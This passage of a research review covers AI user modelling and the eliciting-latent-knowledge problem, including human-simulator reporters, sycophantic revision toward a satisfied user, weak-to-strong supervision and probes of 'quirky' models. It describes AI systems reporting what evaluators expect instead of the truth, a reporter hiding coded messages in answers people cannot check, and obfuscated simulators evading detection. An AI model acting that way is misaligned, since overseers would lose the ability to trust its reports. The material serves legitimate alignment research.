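The full method solved 79.6% of the maths problems, compared with 74.1% for GRPO alone. Most of that gain came with the drafting loop. Training the predictions added 1.8 points, about the same size as the standard error of each score. The effect is still probably real, because prediction training raised the score in all six of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons, which covered three tasks, each with and without the penalty for the user's effort. Prediction training also reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, but made little difference in maths.

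Learning to do the joint task better did not teach the assistant to predict its partner's replies. On coding tasks, the score for overlap in wording between predicted and actual replies rose from 14 to 44 out of 100 with prediction training, but ended at 13 without it. On writing tasks, the score reached 36 with prediction training and 16 without it.

In maths, it reached only 20 even with prediction training. Zeng and colleagues think this is because feedback on maths usually concerns an error in one step. The simulated user has the correct answer, so to predict its objection the assistant has to find the mistake in its own solution. This makes predicting the user nearly the same task as solving the problem, and part of the benefit may come from the assistant learning to check its work. An assistant that learned to predict only whether its answer was right might do as well, but they did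 not test one.

The researchers tested whether the assistant should ask more questions. By the end of training, it asked none in maths, and questions made up only 3% of its actions in coding but 33% in writing, where the opening request leaves most of the document unspecified. When they added a bonus for varying its actions, it asked more questions in all three and its scores fell, from 79.6% to 72.6% in maths and by amounts within the margin of error in coding and writing.

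### A satisfied user and a correct answer

The rules for deciding whether to revise a draft use only the wording of the predicted reply. Question marks and words such as "wrong" and "instead" count as dissatisfaction. On a large set of the simulator's maths replies, the rules flagged 95.6% of replies to wrong answers and 19.6% of replies to right ones. They separate the two so well because the simulated user can tell when an answer is wrong.

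Real users often ask for help because they can't tell whether an answer is right. The programmer, for example, would probably reject the correct fix to the loop and accept the patch that corrupts the daily figures. An assistant that revised until it expected a satisfied reply could discard the right fix and keep the wrong one, which would be a form of sycophancy. In training, the task score discourages this, because the researchers grade code with tests and maths against the known answer. Once the assistant is in use, it has only the predicted reply to guide its revisions. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

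ToM-SWE pairs a coding agent with a second agent that keeps a model of the user. Zhou and colleagues had a simulated user rate each session and found that a satisfied user did not always mean a successful fix. Ratings usually followed results, with a correlation of 0.74. But the simulated user was highly satisfied with a failed fix in 21.5% of cases when the agent had the user model, and in 8.8% when it did not. After reading 44 of these sessions, Zhou and colleagues concluded that the user was rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, and had not been misled about the outcome. Even so, a developer who is pleased with a failed fix has less reason to check it.

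### Keeping a separate model of the user

ToM-SWE's second agent keeps a three-level memory of complete past sessions, a summary of each, and an overall profile of the developer. When an instruction such as "implement a web scraper" leaves a choice open, the coding agent can query the second agent about what this developer would want. The second agent searches its memory and returns advice, perhaps about which library the developer prefers, but doesn't predict the developer's next message. It updates the profile after each session.

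Zhou and colleagues assigned coding and keeping track of the user to separate agents because one agent did badly at both together. In a trial on 100 tasks, a single agent doing both completed 27%, less than half the pair's rate on the full set. Giving the coding agent a search tool for the raw session histories did not close the gap either, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, it lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. In both cases, the agents had the necessary data about the user but had trouble turning it into specific requirements while also working on the code.

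An average coding session cost $1.08, and the second agent, which modelled the user, added $0.17. Using GPT-5 nano, a very small model, as the second agent cut the added cost to $0.02. The two agents still completed 38% of a sample of tasks, about twice the ordinary coding agent's rate on the full set.

In the three-week trial with professional developers, the second agent's suggestions worked best when a request was somewhat vague but still contained technical detail. Developers accepted its suggestions much less often when they called on it without saying what they were working on.

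### Requests based on a mistaken belief

A record of preferences is little help when the user's request is based on a mistake. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who gets an error because Python can't find a package, and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. An agent that follows the request will reinstall the package without fixing the error.

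Flawed requests like this seem to be common. In an exploratory study of real coding sessions, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the user's goal. Agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists a similar failure in troubleshooting, where agents accept a user's loose description of a device without running the diagnostic tool that would show its true state.

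Ruan and colleagues then wrote 390 scenarios in which the user's request depends on a false belief. In one, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One model suggested egg yolk or cornstarch to hold the mixture together, while GPT-5 explained that the paste shouldn't go into the pot that way.

Each model was either simply asked to help or told to work out what the user believed and what sort of person they were, and to use this in its solution. Another language model graded the solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 24.4 out of 100 when simply asked to help and 37.5 when told to consider the user first. Telling it to think step by step raised the score only to 26.0, so the improvement came more from attention to the user than from extra reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 gained less, rising from 32.6 to 37.9, and its score fell on one of the four kinds of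 task.

In another test, Ruan and colleagues gave models the user's true beliefs and background, which generally improved the solutions. Giving them a different user's beliefs and background made the solutions worse on average. A longer conversation helped far more than the instruction did, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.4 after seeing ten turns. These turns contain evidence about both the user's beliefs and the problem, so the two effects are hard to separate.

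Training can also improve this skill. Ruan and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for good solutions and for correct guesses about the user. Its solution score rose from 25.7 to 33.7 on programming tasks with ten turns of conversation. In one of these tasks, a developer blames a failed database connection on the paths to security certificates. The original model tidied up the paths, while the trained model identified that the program was not passing its security settings to the database tool.

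However, every scenario in the benchmark contains a mistake, so a model is never penalized for suspecting that the user is wrong. About half of the instructions in the real coding sessions were sound, so an assistant that always looks for a false belief might correct people who are right. The benchmark can't measure how often that would happen.

### Whether user simulators resemble people

An assistant that learns from a user simulator learns to predict the simulator, which is useful only if people behave in much the same way. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace the simulated customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, all with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose language models as the customer, with a success rate of up to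 77.8%.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They gave their full name, email address and order number at the start, where a person might write only "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and almost never wrote a short one. When something went wrong, people were more likely to accuse the agent, while simulators were more likely to politely try another approach.

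Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Instructions based on these findings made one simulator more humanlike in some respects but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6. The participants were paid to play a part, so real customers may differ from simulators in other ways too.

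Two recent projects try to make user simulators more realistic by giving them something like an inner state. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) represents what a user understands about a topic as a network of small concepts, with links showing which ones depend on others. The simulated user may be unaware of a concept, struggle with it, partly understand it or know it well. A clear explanation raises the user's understanding of a concept by one level, unless the user lacks the background for it or the answer introduces too much at once.

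To test the simulator, KnowSim, Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations in which novice, intermediate and advanced users learned about maths problems or specialist questions from different AI assistants. Where people clearly preferred one of two assistants, KnowSim matched their preference in 53 of 72 comparisons (74%). It did so in all 13 comparisons for maths novices, but did no better than chance for intermediate maths users. Lee and colleagues suggest that more knowledgeable users care about things other than how much they learn. The simulated user also never forgets or gets bored.

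It is less clear that KnowSim's agreement with people comes from its detailed knowledge model. On the one measure that simpler simulators also produce, KnowSim agreed with people in 17 of 22 comparisons and the best simpler simulator in 16.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) observe that people often don't say when an answer is bad and may just reword the request. The researchers trained simulators on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden assessment of the last answer, including a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. Nobody had recorded what the real users were thinking, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer it from the conversations.

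The training made the simulators sound much more like people. The largest simulator scored 0.85 on a measure where 1 means that its messages have the same statistical properties as human ones, compared with 0.51 for a model of the same size that was only told to act as a user. Training improved the simulators' ratings much less. The trained simulator's ratings correlated at 0.45 with the inferred ones, compared with 0.42 for the untrained model's. Naous and colleagues also report better agreement with ratings given by real users.

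The simulator's ratings can replace the separate model that usually judges an assistant's answers during training. Naous and colleagues found that this cut the computation by more than half and produced assistants of similar quality. But they had limited the hidden assessments to faults a user could notice, which makes the simulator more like a real user but less able to judge whether an answer is correct. Training an assistant only on these ratings therefore doesn't reward it for fixing errors the user can't see.

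### People who model the AI

People who reason better about what an AI knows may also get more out of working with it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) examined this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, using the answers of 667 people to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person worked alone first and then with one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

People answered 55.5% of the questions correctly on their own. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16, even though Llama alone got only 39% right. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. In an older set of experiments, people received written advice from an AI and could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse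 than people working alone.

Skill at solving problems alone correlated moderately (0.34) with skill at working with the AI. The correlation was 0.64 among the people whose solo skill the researchers could measure most precisely. Good solo performers tended to do well with the AI, but people's rankings on the two skills differed.

Riedl and Weidmann measured theory of mind by having language models look for signs in people's prompts that the writer was considering what the AI knew and what it needed to be told. People who showed more of these signs did better when working with the AI. The link with solo performance was weaker and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two links was only just statistically significant, so the evidence that this ability helps specifically with collaboration is fairly thin.

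Further support comes from the finding that the same person got better responses from the AI on questions where their prompts showed more of this perspective-taking than usual. Differences between people in general ability or experience can't explain that pattern. But a prompt with useful context tends to get a better response whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew. Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for prompt length and some features of wording, and acknowledge that they can't show that theory of mind caused the improvement.

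They expect skill at collaboration to become more valuable as AI improves, because in their data it helped most on questions the AI tended to get right. It could instead become less valuable if newer models get better at inferring what a vague prompt leaves unsaid.

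## Reporting what the AI knows or what a human would conclude: which is easier to learn

Real users often don't have the correct answers, unlike the simulated user in Zeng and colleagues' maths experiments. A system that learns from users' judgements could learn to answer their questions correctly or to give the answers they would have reached themselves. Which it learns depends partly on which is easier to learn.

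### Two policies that fit the same training data

Christiano posed this problem in 2021. Suppose developers train a system to do a task and also to answer questions about what is happening in the world. They use only questions that people can answer reliably, because they can't mark the others. The system may learn an honest policy of working out what is happening and reporting it, or a human-predicting policy of working out what a person would answer and saying that. The two policies give different answers only when people would be wrong, so they get the same marks on the training questions, and developers can't use those marks to tell which policy the system has learned.

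The patch added the shop's sales of the 31st to those of the 30th. If asked whether the daily sales figures are now correct, a system following the honest policy would answer no, while one following the human-predicting policy would answer yes, because the test passes and the programmer would see nothing wrong.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up to Christiano's work, compares how many bits it takes to specify a policy that answers honestly and one that predicts human answers. Both use the same model of the world, but the honest policy also needs a way to translate the system's internal language into English. The human-predicting policy is shorter on its own because it can treat the question as a string of characters and look up what a person would say on hearing it. But a system that can predict people must already contain a lot of information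 about how they use language, and the honest policy could reuse it, which may well cancel out the difference. This would fail if the system modelled people neuron by neuron, with no explicit vocabulary to reuse, or if its model of their language also included their biases, which the honest policy would then copy.

Christiano proposed a way to offset the honest policy's extra length. The system would produce both an honest answer and a predicted human answer, and training would fill in its model of people under the condition that the two answers agree. Few conceivable models of people satisfy that condition, so imposing it reduces the number of bits needed to specify the right one. If only one candidate in 2^1,000 satisfied it, the reduction would be 1,000 bits.

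The follow-up describes several ways to defeat this approach. One is to use the condition for something else, such as requiring the world model to predict one half of each training example from the other half. That saves so many bits that agreement between the answers adds little. Checking agreement on all possible inputs, not just the training data, should prevent this, but the check has to skip questions that people couldn't be expected to understand. A very short model of a person who understands nothing then passes automatically, and the condition can't save more bits than it takes to specify the shortest model that passes. The follow-up describes this "rocks for brains" problem as basically fatal to the approach.

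### The diamond vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system's main part is a predictor, which takes what a camera shows now and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show later. People judge which forecasts look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such forecasts.

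Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false picture. The forecast would look perfect, but the predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, meaning information that the predictor uses but people can't see on camera. Getting a system to report it is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

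"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first proposes adding a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer.

Christiano and colleagues analyse what the reporter might learn by assuming that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and it gives the probability of some variables once others are known. The two networks may have very different variables. A person's network might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

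A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the ones the person uses. To say where the diamond is, it finds the point that contains the diamond and checks which of the person's categories covers that point. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, applies the person's reasoning to them and reports the conclusion. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond in the room?"

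| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in view of the camera | No | No |
| A robber takes it and the camera shows a convincing fake | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two cases reliably, and there the two reporters agree.

A real network can give the answer a human would give while representing the correct one internally, as Maia-2 did when it predicted beginners' blunders. Jiao and colleagues could retrain it to choose the best moves only because they already knew those moves. The same retraining wouldn't be possible in the vault example, because nobody has the correct answers for the cases that matter.

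Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which that method would produce a human simulator. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely, but in it the reporter's answer has to be plainly wrong and the predictor has to plainly represent the truth.

### Harder training questions

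The builder could separate the two reporters by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scene truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, but one that also reasons in human terms and checks all 100 weaknesses gets it right. That more thorough reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

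AI assistants could teach people the missing physics so that people could label those attacks too. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants would be safe and honest. Even so, understanding something may take more computation than predicting it. For example, a network that explains why a protein folds as it does may be much harder to train than one that only predicts the shape. With similar resources, the predictor could therefore still model things that people don't understand, even with their assistants' help.

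People could instead adopt whatever model of the world gives the best predictions. But that model might have no variable for "diamond", and then they could use it to label only the video.

Better data can rule out some human simulators, but in the worst case at least one will always fit the data. The other proposals therefore try to make the direct translator easier to learn.

### Length of description

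Developers could favour direct translators by penalising complex reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question might increase the translator's advantage, because a translator that only locates diamonds needs very few concepts.

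The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The human simulator stays the same length because its length depends on the human model. The direct translator can get longer because it has to connect the predictor's concepts to people's, and the two can become less alike. For example, a diamond is easy to identify if the predictor represents the world as rigid objects, but if it uses molecules, atoms or fields, each extra layer makes the definition of a diamond longer.

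Suppose, using invented numbers, that describing the simulator takes 200 units and describing the translator takes 5 units for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and people's.

| Layers of abstraction | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 40 | 200 | 200 |
| 60 | 300 | 200 |

The lengths are equal at 40 layers. A complexity penalty favours the translator below that point and the simulator above it.

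Christiano and colleagues concede that their physics example is unrealistic and that the number of layers can't grow forever. They give a more exact example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. The people in this example can see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid. From these counts they infer that there are objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally.

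The predictor in this world tracks individual cells, so a direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. The translator's length therefore grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. A human simulator has to store only how the objects behave. Christiano and colleagues assume that the simulator's length grows more slowly, which would make it shorter than the translator if the objects are large enough.

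How much this matters in practice depends on how far a system's concepts differ from people's. Christiano and colleagues accept that language models may reason mostly in human concepts, which would keep the translator short, but they think some of the models' reasoning may be quite alien and have no short explanation. The simulator may also be easier to learn than the argument assumes. A predictor that forecasts people's behaviour already contains a model of them, which the reporter could reuse. A model of how people make one narrow kind of judgement can also be small, as the five-million-parameter version of Maia-3 suggests.

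### Computation

A short reporter can still take a long time to run. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the whole video, whereas a direct translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done. A penalty on computing time might therefore favour the translator, and its advantage might grow with the size of the predictor, since a larger predictor does more of the inference in advance.

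But translating the predictor's results also takes time, and may be slow if the predictor has 10^13 variables and an answer depends on many of them. Modeling human inference may be fast by comparison if the training cases are easy, as predicting ordinary players' chess moves is for Maia.

Some inferences are extremely hard, such as recovering the text of an encrypted message. Adding them to the training data doesn't help if the predictor can't make them either, because then both reporters fail. The builder needs cases where the truth is hard to infer from the video but easy to find in the predictor's state. Christiano and colleagues had no way to produce enough of these cases, but they couldn't rule out that a way exists. They found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

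### Variables computed early

A human simulator depends on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, but a direct translator can use variables that the predictor computes earlier. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. If asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people will believe. Developers could therefore penalise reporters for using variables that take a lot of computation to reach.

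The breaker replies with a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the robber will take the diamond, but it can already predict with certainty that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can then save time by saying that the diamond is safe as soon as it finds good evidence either that this is true or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors it.

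### Consistency between answers

A human simulator may give answers that look reasonable one at a time but form an odd pattern together. In an example by Christiano and colleagues, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. The vault's actions include repeatedly accessing one part of a computer's memory. The predictor calculates a 49% chance that this will corrupt the camera so that the diamond appears safe, and a 1% chance of stopping the robber. People see nothing special about the memory access and put both chances at 1%.

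The diamond will therefore appear safe about half the time. A human simulator has to explain this in human terms, and people consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. It will report each about 25% of the time, but almost never both together, because either one is enough to explain the video. Two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. A direct translator would report them as independent, so developers could penalise the negative correlation in the simulator's reports.

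A more elaborate simulator could look for correlations that people might check and adjust its answers to remove them. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong. The simulator might learn this with little computation from a model only twice the size of the human one, while the predictor could be a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues call their case against consistency checks far from conclusive, and think some such check might still give the translator a large computational advantage.

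### Predictable mistakes in the labels

All these arguments assume perfect labels. If people mislabel examples in ways that a system can predict, a human simulator fits the training data better than an honest reporter.

To illustrate, suppose people provide 10,000 yes-or-no labels and 1% of them are wrong in predictable ways. An honest reporter disagrees with 100 labels. The cost of this is the number of extra bits it takes to record the labels when starting from the honest answers. For each label, that is

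−0.01 × log2(0.01) − 0.99 × log2(0.99) ≈ 0.0808 bits

or about 808 bits in total. A simulator that predicts the errors saves all 808 bits. If training favours whichever reporter gives the shortest total description, the honest one wins only if it is more than 808 bits shorter than the simulator. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, it would have to be about 8,080 bits shorter. More data of the same quality therefore makes the problem worse. Random errors don't have this effect, because neither reporter can predict them.

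Christiano and colleagues think labelling errors are easier to manage than differences in the reporters' simplicity. They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and using an AI critic to point out possible human mistakes. Developers could also discard or recheck the few examples that do most to push the reporter toward human errors. If an honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples, they think training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, but the rate in the illustration is 100 times that limit.

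### The 2022 prize proposals

*ELK prize results* describes a contest that the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked, held in early 2022. The contest received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples already published. The organisers then found further counterexamples to the main types of winning proposal.

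Several entrants suggested penalising a reporter if it helps to predict people. A human simulator contains a model of human reasoning, so it should also help to predict other things about people, such as how unsure they would be. Developers could train a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalise the reporter if that model does well. Or they could measure how much they would have to change the reporter to make it predict people well. Unlike withholding information about people from the system, this approach leaves the predictor's knowledge intact.

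The counterexample to these proposals is an obfuscated human simulator. Cryptographers think it may be possible to scramble a program so that it still runs but nobody can adapt its workings to another purpose. Weaker scrambling would be enough to defeat these proposals. If the simulator is much shorter and faster than the direct translator, a scrambled version could still be shorter and faster, and the second model would learn nothing useful from it. These proposals received only honourable mentions.

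Nobody would have to design the scrambling, because the penalty itself rewards a reporter for simulating people in a way the second model can't detect. But the Alignment Research Center showed only that such a reporter could exist, and gave no evidence that ordinary training would produce one.

The table shows four of the ideas that won prizes.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
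|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers contain information that a human simulator leaves out | The reporter hides a code in answers that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon |
| Penalise abrupt changes in the answers | As a robber covers the camera faster and faster, the simulator's answer flips once the move is too quick to see | The predictor's own state may be abrupt, as when adding "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence |
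| Compress the predictor's state so that nobody can reconstruct the video from it | The simulator needs the video | The best compression may keep only what people would conclude |
| Train reporters for a series of increasingly powerful predictors | Each honest reporter needs only a small update | A predictor may develop a new way of reasoning, for which a simulator is easier to add than a translator |

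The last proposal is close to a common view among machine-learning researchers, that a system will stay honest if it learns honesty early, because each later change is small. The counterexample works only if the system develops a very different way of reasoning and if translating that reasoning is harder than simulating people. If the system's concepts change gradually, the optimistic view could still be right.

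### Reporters that reason for themselves

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the real fault of a "human simulator" is that the reporter works out answers on its own and ignores what the predictor has already found. The name can misleadingly suggest a system that tries to look good to people. If developers train a system only on questions that people can answer, and every label is correct, the system may well learn to work out the answers as a person would. It doesn't need the extra step of predicting what a person would say. It will still fail on much harder questions, because its training didn't teach it to answer them.

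On this view, the reporter fails because it lacks an ability, so changing its goal would not solve the problem. It has to be structured to read the answer from a predictor that has learned more than people know. A human simulator is only one of many reporters that lack this structure. Others might reason unlike people and still answer all the training questions correctly.

The objection weakens proposals that look for signs of human modelling, because a reporter that reasons in its own way might show none. It matters less for the arguments about length and computation, since Christiano and colleagues define a human simulator by how it computes its answers, not by its goals. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* also accepts that mistakes in the labels make a system more likely to learn to predict people's answers. If 1% of the labels had predictable errors, a reporter that simply reasons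 well would incur the same 808-bit penalty as any other honest reporter.

### A formal version of the problem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate the problem using causal influence diagrams, which show variables as nodes and causal influences as arrows. Each node stands for a chance event, a decision or a utility (a score that training tries to increase). An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the decision-maker can observe the variable. All other variables are latent for that decision.

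In one example, an AI system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the system nor its developers observe it. The system may still be able to infer whether the sun was shining. The developers can't reward it directly for being right about this, so the diagram of the example has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

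Friedl and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible value z,

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = z | observations)

Here P_A is the probability according to the system's own model of the world, so honest answers can be false. A football referee who relies on assistants with 99% accuracy is honest but not truthful when they are wrong. An evaluation simulator gives the answer its evaluator would think most likely. It generalises the human simulator, since the evaluator may be a person or some other process.

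The main results concern "robustly capable" systems, which choose the best policy for their goal however circumstances change. The results also depend on technical conditions on the environment.

- If a system's observations are enough to determine the truth, then above a certain level of capability its honest answers are always truthful.
- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that is robustly capable at the training objective is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the system's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.
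- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any method that is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable in training.

To prove the last result, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. When the evaluator makes no mistakes, exactly the same policies are best for both goals. A system that always tries to match the evaluator therefore does perfectly in training, but it also gives the evaluator's answer when the evaluator is wrong. A training method that favors neither goal may produce a system that pursues either one.

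The word "impossibility" in the title overstates this result. The theorem shows only that methods that don't distinguish between equally capable systems can't guarantee an honest one. A penalty on length or computing time does distinguish between them, so the theorem doesn't rule out the proposals of Christiano and colleagues. The result about learnable mistakes is limited too, because it applies only to systems that perform optimally. A real learner biased toward short descriptions might not copy a few predictable errors if doing so took more bits than it saved.

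Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The ambiguity in the training data therefore exists even when no translation is needed. But in that case a direct translator should be short and fast, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that a learner biased toward simplicity would learn the simulator.

### How likely the failure is

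Christiano and colleagues chose to study the worst case because they fear that a method could work for human-level AI but fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to replace it. A counterexample shows that a method can't guarantee an honest reporter. It doesn't show how often the method would fail, because the breaker chooses the predictor and nobody knows how often training produces predictors of that kind. Only experiments on trained models can provide evidence of how often it does. A series of failed proposals also doesn't prove that no method can work.

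Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works in the worst case at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. He and his colleagues didn't know whether the mismatch between human and machine concepts accounted for 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. Some of the difficulty might also come from predictors that themselves learn or plan.

In practice, they recommended training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Only one reporter then has to detect the problem. A reporter that imitates people would rarely report tampering when a person wouldn't, so they argued that developers should take even a single report seriously. The argument fails if developers reward reporters for reporting tampering or for disagreeing with one another.

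## What models learn when people judge their answers

Theory can describe a system that learns to give the answer its judges expect, but only experiments on trained models can show whether this happens. A model can reproduce a judge's mistakes with or without modelling the judge. Suppose a company's reviewers keep approving loops that stop a day early. A model trained on their verdicts might come to treat `range(1, last_day)` as covering the whole month, copying the reviewers' error without representing the reviewers. Or it might model the reviewers, representing correctly how ranges work and also learning that these reviewers get them wrong.

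Both models give the same answers as long as the reviewers stay the same. To tell the models apart, researchers have to keep the question fixed and change either the reviewers or the information the model has about them. A model that has only copied the error will not change its answer.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human judge with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger "student" on those flawed labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they trained another copy of it on correct labels. Their measure compares the three scores:

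performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best possible student − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60% and the best possible student scores 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap between them. A student that copied every one of the supervisor's labels would score 60% and recover none of it.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. When a model of about GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4 on 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about 25% of the gap. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even those that contradicted the labels, it recovered nearly 80%. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. That task is the closest to how developers train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a "reward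 model" learns to predict people's preferences, and the assistant then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that always gave the right answer would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right, but the students often agreed noticeably more than that. Some of this agreement could come from questions that are hard for both models. But when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, which suggests it was learning the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

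A student may also improve because it and its supervisor know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this idea to explain how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%.

This design can show whether a student copies its supervisor's errors, but not whether it has formed a model of the supervisor, because each student has only one supervisor and learns nothing about it beyond its labels. Burns and colleagues also warn that their results may be too optimistic. GPT-4 may not have already had a representation of how a small language model errs, whereas future systems will probably represent people well and could imitate them more easily.

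In a later experiment, AI agents recovered almost the whole gap, at least for small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of human preferences between chatbot replies and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% on the same data within five days.

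One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, modelled the supervisor's mistakes. It estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, combined this with the student's own prediction and trained the student on the corrected labels, which helped the student avoid repeating the supervisor's mistakes. However, when the researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved results by only half a point, which is within the margin of error. They think the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels.

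### Models that answer wrongly on cue

A model that gives a wrong answer may still represent the right one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". In one of their 12 datasets, the model judges whether a sum is right. It should accept 23 + 45 = 68 for Alice, but for Bob it should accept only a result whose first digit is one too high, such as 78.

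The researchers trained linear probes on the models' internal vectors using only prompts with Alice's name. In those prompts, the model's answer is the right answer, so a probe could have learned to detect either. They tested the probes on prompts with Bob's name, where the two differ. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would have failed, but the probes mostly still identified the right answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference between the models' untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Methods that used no labels did less well, recovering 54% in the harder test.

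Mallen and colleagues also fitted a detector to the probes' normal readings on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Such a detector could warn that something unusual was happening even if nobody could recover the right answer.

These results resemble what Jiao and colleagues found in Maia-2, which represented threats that it predicted a beginner would overlook. The same caution applies, because each of these models also had to answer as Alice and so needed to represent the truth. A model trained to answer only as Bob might have stopped representing it. The experiment shows that a model can represent the truth and still give a different answer for a particular person. The model may not represent Bob as someone with beliefs, since switching between two rules according to the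 name would be enough to produce the same answers.

### Sycophancy

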